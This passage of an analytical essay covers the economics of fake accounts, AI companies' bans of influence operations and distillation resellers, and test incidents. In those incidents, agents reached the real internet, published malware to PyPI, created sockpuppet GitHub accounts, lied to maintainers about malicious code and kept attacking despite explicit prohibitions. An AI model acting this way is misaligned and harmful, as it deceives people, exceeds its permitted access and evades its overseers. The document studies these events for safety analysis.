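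The total cost also depends on how many accounts the operator needs. On the same assumptions, an AI agent that needs only five accounts would pay about $7 a day at $5 an attempt. High prices are therefore a much bigger problem for someone running a bot army than for an agent trying to keep a few accounts open.

A cloud account costs more than a phone code because it may also need a payment card and a usable allowance of computing power. In *SecuritySnack*, DomainTools found a seller asking $30, $45 or $70 for ready-made Amazon Web Services accounts. The price probably depended on how much computing power or credit came with the account. An agent that had to replace a $70 account every week would pay $10 a day. An agent with any real income could afford that, if the seller is honest and the account works.

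### What the price leaves out

The price of a code doesn't include the risk that the platform closes the account soon after sign-up. Suppose the platform closes half of the operator's new accounts within an hour, and the rest still last seven days. Counting the early closures as failures cuts the success rate from 50% to 25% and doubles the daily cost to $57.

Sellers also cheat their customers, who can't easily complain to the police. In the Twitter study, someone logged back into 10% of the accounts after the researchers bought them, and sellers resold 6% to other buyers. One seller tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times.

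A new account also lacks the reputation of the old one. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) analysed about 38,000 accounts advertised for sale. The median asking price was $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok, thousands of times the price of a phone code. Sellers may get less than they ask, but the gap gives some idea of what followers and an established history are worth. This market also slightly weakens the scarcity view, because an operator with enough money can buy a reputation instead of building one.

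The remaining cost is labour, which AI agents may make cheaper. But labour for simple registrations is already cheap, so there is little left to save. In the Google study, people solved CAPTCHAs for $0.70 per thousand. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid workers $251.90 to create 2,290 YouTube accounts, or $0.11 each. Those accounts were also hard to link because many people had made them.

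AI could save operators more on the daily work of making accounts look genuine. Suppose workers earning $3 an hour spend two minutes a day on each of the 1,000 accounts. That takes 33 hours and costs $100 a day, more than three times the $29 spent on codes. If an AI agent could do the same work for $10, the total would fall from $129 to $39. Doubling the price of codes would then raise the total by 74% rather than 22%.

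## Bans by AI companies of state-linked groups and reseller networks

Someone banned from ChatGPT can buy another phone verification code and open a new account, as spammers do. But an AI company can see much more of what its customers are doing than a social network can, which may help it recognise a banned customer who returns.

### What an AI company can see

Social networks see a propagandist's finished posts, but an AI company whose model helped write them also has the prompts, which can reveal what the user is doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, associated with Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to polish status reports on covert campaigns against critics of the government. Some workers in Cambodian scam operations volunteered what they did, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

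The company also sees how much each customer uses its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis. Sending it once would not get a customer banned, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sending variations of it tens of thousands of times would suggest a distillation attack.

Shared payment methods are a third clue that accounts are linked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that accounts it traced to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. The request patterns are useful because an operator who changes cards may keep sending the same unusual prompts.

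But AI companies see little of what happens outside their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of suspicious activity in a "gray zone" of requests that might be innocent, such as translating text or fixing code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of dating apps on which Claude played about three quarters of the supposed singles and sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

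Reseller networks, which sell access to AI models through many accounts they control, make all three clues less reliable. One account may carry requests from many unrelated people, and the payment details belong to the reseller or to the owner of a stolen card.

### Anthropic's ban totals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in its August 2025 update (Anthropic, 2025). The total rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026).

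| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The last total is almost eight times the previous one, or about 63,000 bans a day. Anthropic does not explain the increase.

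A change in the rules probably doesn't explain most of the increase. The first two updates mention only violations of Anthropic's usage policy, while the later ones add violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its list of supported countries. But those added grounds already applied to the 1.45 million bans in late 2025. Anthropic may have gained many more customers, become better at detecting abuse, or started banning more of the accounts that fail its identity checks. I suspect mass-registered accounts make up most of the increase, because resellers open accounts by the thousand and the number of individual offenders is unlikely to have grown eightfold in six months.

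Anthropic's ban totals combine very different users. A spy who uses Claude to break into a ministry counts as one banned account, and so does a student in Beijing who uses it for homework, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. A reseller with 5,000 throwaway accounts counts 5,000 times. Anthropic also doesn't publish how long the accounts lasted or how many abusive ones it missed, so its totals, like Facebook's, can't show whether bans suppress abuse or abusers just replace their accounts.

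Bans rose eightfold but reversals on appeal rose 25-fold, so Anthropic either made mistakes more often or became more willing to admit them. It reversed 42,000 bans in six months, and the number of mistaken bans was probably higher, because some honest people don't bother to appeal. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed bans were reversed, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is surely far too high, since resellers have little reason to appeal bans on throwaway accounts.

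Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's filing for a share sale. Some rule-breakers therefore seem to keep their accounts long enough to spend a lot. Anthropic warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth. Meta faced a similar conflict between enforcement and revenue with its fraudulent advertisers.

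### The groups OpenAI banned

OpenAI publishes case studies rather than totals. Between February 2024 and October 2025 it reported on more than 40 networks, including hackers, scammers and propagandists. The table covers ten influence campaigns from the two OpenAI reports already mentioned and three later ones: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. OpenAI chose most of the campaign names.

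| Campaign and date of report | Who ran the accounts, according to OpenAI | Some of the evidence | Work done without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, October 2025 | Operators in Russia, apparently a marketing company | Same fake news sites as in a 2024 case | Making videos with other companies' AI tools |
| Nine—emdash Line, October 2025 | Operators in China | Generated text appeared in posts on X | Running the accounts on X |
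| "Cyber special operations", February 2026 | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement | Status reports and a rare hashtag | Attacking a Japanese politician |
| No Bell, February 2026 | A user probably in Russia | A lead from Meta, and a manager's instructions in Russian | Making images with Google's Gemini |
| Fish Food, February 2026 | People linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | Generated text appeared on Rybar's channels | Running channels with large followings |
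| Data Center Bandwagon, June 2026 | Probably a Chinese technology company working for provincial governments | Work reports that the users shared with ChatGPT | Running fake personas on social media |
| Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | Users in China, exact employer unknown | Police vocabulary in the prompts | Spreading false claims about OpenAI |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Operators in Russia | Russian prompts asking ChatGPT to hide signs of a Russian author | Filling a website with copied articles |
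| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Operators in Russia | Internal reports on pay and hiring | Research by unsuspecting employees |
| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | Operators in Iran, possibly working for hire | Persian prompts and seven fake journalists | Getting articles into real publications |

OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from Russia or China, so many of these operators had already got past one check by using VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. Checking network addresses may keep out casual users, but evidently not people who deceive foreign audiences professionally.

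The strength of the attributions varies. OpenAI linked one set of accounts to hackers who targeted Taiwan's chip industry, partly because an email address used to register with ChatGPT had reportedly also been used to send fraudulent messages. Another group's use of Korean, its working hours and an overlap with a security firm's findings pointed towards North Korea, but OpenAI said it couldn't make the attribution independently.

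Stop News is the clearest case of ban evasion in the table. OpenAI banned it in October 2024, but a year later it was using ChatGPT to write for the same websites, which posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. The operators now generated far fewer images and more scripts for short videos. Their social media following was small, with 172 followers on their main X account and about 1,900 each on their YouTube and TikTok channels.

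In another case, OpenAI banned a campaign it called A2Z in 2024, and Anthropic later found the same people using Claude. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published details of its case. Otherwise, each company would have recorded a ban without knowing that the operator had returned elsewhere.

OpenAI was less sure about Tech and Tariffs. One Tech and Tariffs account on X had posted images that Nine—emdash Line had also used, but OpenAI considered this too little evidence to connect the two. Propagandists on the same side borrow each other's material, so linking accounts by subject is riskier here than it was on Wikipedia, where it worked well for catching banned editors.

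### What the bans stopped

OpenAI can ban propagandists from using its models to write, but it can't close the social media accounts, websites and front organisations that distribute the writing. After it banned the Nine—emdash Line accounts, a Philippine news site found part of the network still active on X.

In mid-October 2025, the user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The campaign went ahead anyway, apparently without ChatGPT, and by the end of the month the user returned with a status report on it. The user's other reports mention models that teams ran on their own machines, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

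The campaign had little success on social media. According to the user, platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts within days, and its surviving YouTube videos had single-digit views. The social networks' bans may therefore have hurt it more than losing ChatGPT did, although poor material could also explain the tiny audience.

Fish Food shows why an audience can matter more than a writing tool, since someone with a large following can write tweets without the tool. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

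OpenAI checked 36 articles on the International Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, so the site did not depend on ChatGPT for its articles either. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. The ban therefore removed the part of the campaign that was easiest to replace.

Dark Clark reached more people than most campaigns OpenAI has disrupted. OpenAI rated it 5 out of 6 on a scale that measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and spread fake recordings. In one, an employee of Bolivia's water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, a claim the government had to deny. The operators also used ChatGPT to help with fake leaked documents and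 scripts for recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them creating material for the campaign. The ban therefore took away a tool used mainly for office work, while the organisation still had its staff, name and contacts.

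The Iranian operators had similar assets. They got almost 100 articles into about a dozen publications, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, the month OpenAI disclosed the campaign. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and their pitches to editors, but any good model could do that. They would find it harder to replace editors who trusted their fake journalists.

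Public exposure may therefore do more damage than the ban. Dark Clark needed employees who didn't know they were working for Russians, and Bogus Bylines needed editors who believed its journalists were real. OpenAI's disclosure could undermine both operations if those employees and editors read it. A French government agency found that Stop News used far fewer AI images after Meta and OpenAI published reports about it, which is some evidence that exposure changes behaviour.

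A ban might disrupt a hacking group more when AI does most of the group's work. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group, apparently the Russian state-linked Midnight Blizzard, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware, and rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. People stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

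Losing Claude would stop those agents until the group connected another model. The group would still have its finished malware and the data it had stolen, including more than 300,000 national identity records. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation but doesn't report how quickly the group recovered. The recovery time would be the most useful thing to know, because this operation resembles a self-sustaining agent more closely than a propagandist with a chatbot does.

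### The February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's largest published cases involve companies that used Claude's answers in bulk for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders from distilling Claude without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of running such campaigns through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three targeted Claude's reasoning or its ability to write code and use tools.

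Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, using network addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to senior staff's public profiles. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans.

The post includes no response from the three companies, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic competes with them and used the post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Its claims about their motives therefore call for some caution, though it ought to know how many requests it received. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* notes that other American labs have made similar accusations.

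The companies reached Claude through reseller networks. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts open at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. According to Anthropic, "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place." The accounts were spread across Anthropic's own service and several cloud companies, so no single closure could cut off the network.

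### What 670 exchanges per account implies

The totals give a rough idea of how much the companies got from each account:

16 million exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

An account making 20 exchanges a day reaches 670 exchanges in about a month, and one making 100 a day reaches it in about a week. In a later campaign, Alibaba's accounts averaged up to about 860 a day at their peak, and at that rate an account would reach 670 in less than 19 hours. The average is therefore consistent with either fast detection or slow detection of lightly used accounts.

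The overall average also hides large differences. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even if it used 999, each account averaged about 3,400 exchanges, five times the overall average. Moonshot used different types of account, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise.

If most of the reseller's 20,000 open accounts are among the 24,000 accounts in the disclosure, then most of the disclosed accounts were open at the same time and few had needed replacing. That would suggest slow detection, but Anthropic doesn't say how far the two figures overlap.

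Some of the delay may also have been deliberate, because an investigator who closes every suspicious account immediately learns less about who is behind them. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company switch nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic says it now tries to trace reseller accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one by one. This gives the operator more time, but the operator may then lose all its accounts at once.

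An AI company trying to catch up with the best models in the world could easily have afforded to replace 24,000 accounts. If each account needs only a phone code, at $0.10 an attempt with half of the attempts succeeding, replacing them all costs $4,800. If each costs $70, like the most expensive ready-made cloud accounts in the previous section, the total is about $1.7 million, or roughly 10 cents an exchange. The companies or their resellers also had to pay for using Claude, unless they used stolen cards.

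A ban also can't take back answers the account has already received. Followers and ratings are lost with an account, but a company that has saved 670 exchanges can train on them indefinitely.

### The campaigns after February

Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese companies of further distillation. These are the cases for which it gives both exchanges and accounts:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account |
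|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000, plus a second group | unknown |
| Moonshot | ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Zhipu | ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 270 |

These are only parts of some campaigns. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The September report, like the February post, contains only Anthropic's account.

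Alibaba's campaign was more than nine times as large as the three in February combined, so publicity and better detection hadn't stopped the practice five months after the first disclosure. The campaign also probably got far more exchanges from each account than the earlier ones did. If its second group of accounts was as big as the first, each account averaged about 15,000 exchanges, which would take 18 days even at the peak rate.

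Alibaba also had a second group of accounts ready, and quickly moved its requests there when Anthropic banned the first. Like the dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan, these spares make the delay in replacing banned accounts very short. But Anthropic found that some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and closing a shared network can disrupt several customers at once.

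The fraudulent accounts in the table and in February's disclosure add up to about 36,000, not counting Alibaba's second group. Even if Anthropic banned all of them in the first half of 2026, they would be about 0.3% of the accounts it banned in that period, so its most damaging cases would barely affect its totals.

Zhipu's experience suggests that safeguards built into a model can succeed where bans don't. The company tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

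Anthropic has also tried to reduce what an operator gains from each account before a ban. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes its answers less useful for training another model. This helps even if the account lasts just as long.

### Access without an account

Some people use stolen API keys to access a model without registering. A business that builds software on Claude receives a key for its programs, and anyone who steals that key can send requests that are billed to the business.

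Anthropic reports that criminals it suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys during several break-ins. One of them used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. In that time, the criminals broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an attack on a charity. They also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

No sign-up check would have stopped this, because a legitimate customer had already passed them all. The payment trail also led to the victim. The provider could still detect the attack from the prompts, but would then have to cut off an honest company, at least until it got a new key. Three weeks is far longer than the few minutes that most fake Facebook accounts last.

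Stolen keys may be easy to replace. One member of the group searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these gave access to AI models, but the search could run with little human effort.

Other people used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot returned the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. One Moonshot customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of someone in Chengdu and asked whether they were behaving abnormally. This customer had no Anthropic account to ban, so Anthropic could only try to close Moonshot's.

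A company that wants training data may not need a reseller's account. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Some resellers save what their customers type and sell it. A buyer can use a transcript even if the account that produced it was closed months before the sale.

Open-weight models limit provider bans more than anything else does. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy and run it, with no account to close and nobody reading the prompts. A cloud company could still shut down a rented server, but not a machine the operator owns. The Chinese teams in OpenAI's February report seem to have run open-weight models themselves for much of their work.

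Even so, the best closed models must still offer some advantage. Moonshot and DeepSeek make their own models and still went to great trouble to use Claude. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT to attack American AI, although they could have used a Chinese model and avoided the ban. OpenAI doesn't know why. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better English, or the operators were used to it. A ban has some effect if it pushes such people onto a worse model, but that effect shrinks as the free models improve.

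### The cases nobody publishes

All this evidence comes from operators who were caught. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI calls its findings about Chinese government users a "limited snapshot". Neither company reports how many operators it suspected but couldn't identify, or how long the typical operator lasted.

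The operators who got caught were probably less careful than those who didn't. Several of OpenAI's best cases rest on documents that users gave to ChatGPT, such as staff reports, budgets and plans. Someone who used ChatGPT only to correct grammar, and kept such documents out of it, would have given OpenAI much less evidence. We therefore can't conclude from these cases that AI companies are good at spotting state-linked groups in general.

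The selection of published cases could also make bans look weaker than they are. A campaign that comes back after a year makes a more interesting case study than an amateur who loses an account and gives up, so the selection favours persistent, well-funded operators, whom a ban is least likely to stop.

A better test would follow a random sample of the 11.4 million banned accounts. Anthropic could check how many of their holders returned within, say, 90 days, using the same signals it uses to trace resellers. The test would still miss anyone who returned unrecognised or moved to a competitor. If several AI companies compared their records, they could find some of those who moved, as OpenAI did with A2Z.

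## What happened when AI agents tried to open accounts

People opened almost all the accounts described so far, even where AI models then did much of the work. An agent that opens its own accounts could keep replacing them after its operator lost interest. METR's test agents of 2023 were far from able to do this. But in two incidents that became known in July 2026, both during security tests, agents registered with real services without human help.

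### What the controlled tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025. It divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, covering skills such as renting servers, making money and getting past identity checks. Models at the time struggled to get past the identity checks.

The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50% in 15 of the 20 families. The score was the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. That is a lenient standard for most jobs, but it suits registration, because an agent that wants one account needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

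1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With ten attempts, an agent has a 50% chance of opening at least one account when *s*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is only about 7%. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a platform that blocks the agent's network address after the first failure also blocks the next nine.

RepliBench tested models that are now several generations old. The July 2026 incidents involved much stronger models, but they came from tests that were not designed to study account registration.

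### The package registry

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. It did so during an exercise built by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models.

The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of data. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

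The model read in one of the made-up company's documents that new developers should install a particular PyPI package, which didn't exist. It reasoned that if it published malware under that name, the company's computers would install it.

To publish anything, the agent needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried to get money for a paid one. It tried credentials for online payment services, looked for cryptocurrency, and typed a dummy card number into what was apparently a real checkout page. None of this worked. It then went back to the email step and found a free provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

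In September, Anthropic published a timeline that numbers the model's actions up to 1,881:

| Actions | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet with credentials it had found in the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number and, briefly, for money |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which real machines installed |
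| 1456–1560 | Collected login details and used them against a real company |
| 1685–1881 | Worked on a second malicious package |

The agent took about 1,300 actions, or 70% of the session, between deciding to publish and first publishing. Anthropic says the agent spent most of the session trying to upload the package, although the timeline highlights nothing between actions 560 and 1395. A person with a phone could have registered in minutes, so the checks slowed this agent far more than they would have slowed a human criminal.

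The agent didn't need much money. Phone codes for many services sell for pennies, but it had no way to pay anyone even that.

PyPI's email check was only as strict as the laxest email provider it accepted. PyPI evidently refuses addresses from some disposable-mail providers, but the agent kept trying until it found one that PyPI hadn't blocked. The agent never solved the phone problem or the money problem, because with that provider it didn't need to.

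Those 1,300 actions also overstate the work needed to open a replacement account. Much of that work was finding a suitable provider, and an agent that has found one can use it again until somebody blocks it. PyPI could therefore make more work for the agent by refusing that provider's addresses than by closing the account. Google's experience with cheap phone numbers supports the same conclusion.

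### What the registry caught and missed

PyPI has bot protection on its registration page. At action 81, the model wrote that this protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it recognised that uploading malware to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and carried on.

PyPI did better after publication, when its security systems automatically removed the package within about an hour. By then, the package had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. The only known victim was a vendor whose scanner leaked its login details, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

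An hour was enough to do that damage, just as a day was enough for throwaway Twitter accounts to spread Islamic State links.

Removing a package doesn't by itself ban its publisher, and Anthropic's July report mentions no ban. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

Nobody seems to have connected the package with an AI agent at the time. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in late July, found the incident and told PyPI. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

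The search was for break-ins, so it doesn't show how often agents succeeded in registering accounts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but an agent that had only opened an email account presumably wouldn't have counted.

Mythos 5 ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released models. Anthropic tested the filters of Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, and found that they would have stopped the attack. This suggests they would also stop similar requests from ordinary customers. However, the filters detect signs of a cyberattack, so an agent that opens an email account for a more mundane purpose might not trigger them.

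### False identities on GitHub

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the second incident, which took place between July 25 and 28, 2026. AISI was comparing two practice networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These percentages are uncertain because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

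The worst run lasted about a day and a half. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduces parts of AISI's technical report on it. The agent searched GitHub for keywords from the exercise and mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of it. It opened an account and proposed a code change to the project, which it presented as a fix for a crash but which contained malware. It also emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names.

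Another GitHub user ran the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this. It then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". In its reasoning, the agent had planned to leave a few minutes between the posts so they wouldn't look coordinated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also replaced the malware with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. A maintainer refused the change.

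The agent broke GitHub's rule that a human must create each account, a rule that GitHub's email check can hardly enforce.

The second account was useful because it seemed to belong to a different person. Other users would have had to link the two accounts to discover otherwise, and they had little evidence besides timing and tone. GitHub can see technical data that users can't, but the agent was also disguising its network address.

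The maintainer could recognize the attack from the code alone, without linking the account to anything else. This is encouraging for sites where people review contributions before accepting them. But AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

GitHub's network checks helped indirectly. The agent sent its traffic through an anonymity network to get past them, and AISI's security monitoring flagged that traffic on the morning of July 28. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The checks made the agent easier to detect, but this mattered only because AISI was monitoring the machine it ran on. An operator who wanted the agent to succeed would have ignored the alert or never set one up.

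AISI then told GitHub what had happened. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, and the two organisations removed what the agent had left behind. AISI's summary doesn't mention GitHub closing any of the accounts before then.

In October, AISI (2026) still reported no real-world harm from the incident. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute called the incident the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

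A mistake in the prompt explains part of this behaviour. In some runs, it led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. But other agents behaved the same way with the correct instructions.

### Accounts for the next agent

One agent posted public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used.

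Those later agents got an account with almost no effort, because only the first agent had faced the sign-up check. Human operators get the same benefit when they buy accounts or keep spare ones, but these agents were in separate test runs and no person had arranged the handover.

If an agent takes 500 actions to open an account that ten agents then use, that works out to 50 actions per agent. But if the platform closes the account, all ten lose access. The platform can also easily find instructions posted in public, if it knows to look for them.

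### Whether agents take no for an answer

Neither incident shows whether a ban can discourage an agent the way bans may have discouraged some Islamic State supporters. But when people challenged the agent on GitHub, it considered continuing under a new identity, which would effectively have been ban evasion. Follow-up experiments by both organisations show more about how hard it is to make these models stop.

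In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had apparently believed that the real systems were simulated. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

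In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each piece of evidence from the PyPI run on its own and judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. In another experiment, reruns started from the point where the model was about to commit itself to PyPI, with added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

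A blunter message worked better. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the machine at the other end was a live host on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by the original route in any rerun, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

That result has some bearing on bans, because the model read the line in the output of a tool, and an agent would probably read a notice that its account had been closed in the same place. A clear notice might therefore stop an agent from going back to that site, though it could still look for another. But the line meant that the model was about to attack a real system, whereas a ban notice means only that one company doesn't want the agent there.

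Even the user's own instructions became less effective after a few turns. Anthropic added a reminder that the model must not touch any system its task didn't name. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns had passed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes similar experiments that AISI ran on its own incident. Long-running agents write summaries to keep track of their earlier work. AISI took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malware, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

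After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition thus worked 88% of the time, much better than evidence alone, but that is still a poor rate for an agent that may face the same decision hundreds of times.

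Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even when they said an attack would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected a test. Newer models also did better in Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Many of these experiments started mid-task, when the model was already heading toward something harmful, so they may overstate how stubborn the models would be from a fresh start.

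When Anthropic's researchers reran the PyPI session up to action 81 and asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing, it replied that registering a throwaway account wasn't the harmful act itself, and that it would stop if it met identity verification that looked genuine. Both sets of experiments show that Mythos 5's statements are poor predictors of its actions, so this reply is weak evidence that an identity check would have stopped it.

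### Getting in without registering

In two of Anthropic's other incidents, the models broke into companies without registering with them, using weak passwords, exposed login details and other basic flaws. One of the models then got into several strangers' cloud accounts. Sign-up checks can't stop this, just as they can't stop the use of stolen API keys.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases, some of them on American government websites. Anthropic sorts the behaviour into four categories:

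- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on what Claude could fetch

Account registration isn't one of the categories, so the report doesn't obviously add to the known cases. The third category comes close because services often give tokens only to registered or paying users, so an agent that gets around the token requirement may not need an account. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier incidents.

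### Two emails from self-described agents

*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published by the security expert Bruce Schneier in September 2026, contains two emails from senders who called themselves autonomous AI agents. When a reader wondered whether a person had written them, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both read like AI. Nobody has verified the claims in either email, but the first is unusually specific about what stops an agent from signing up.

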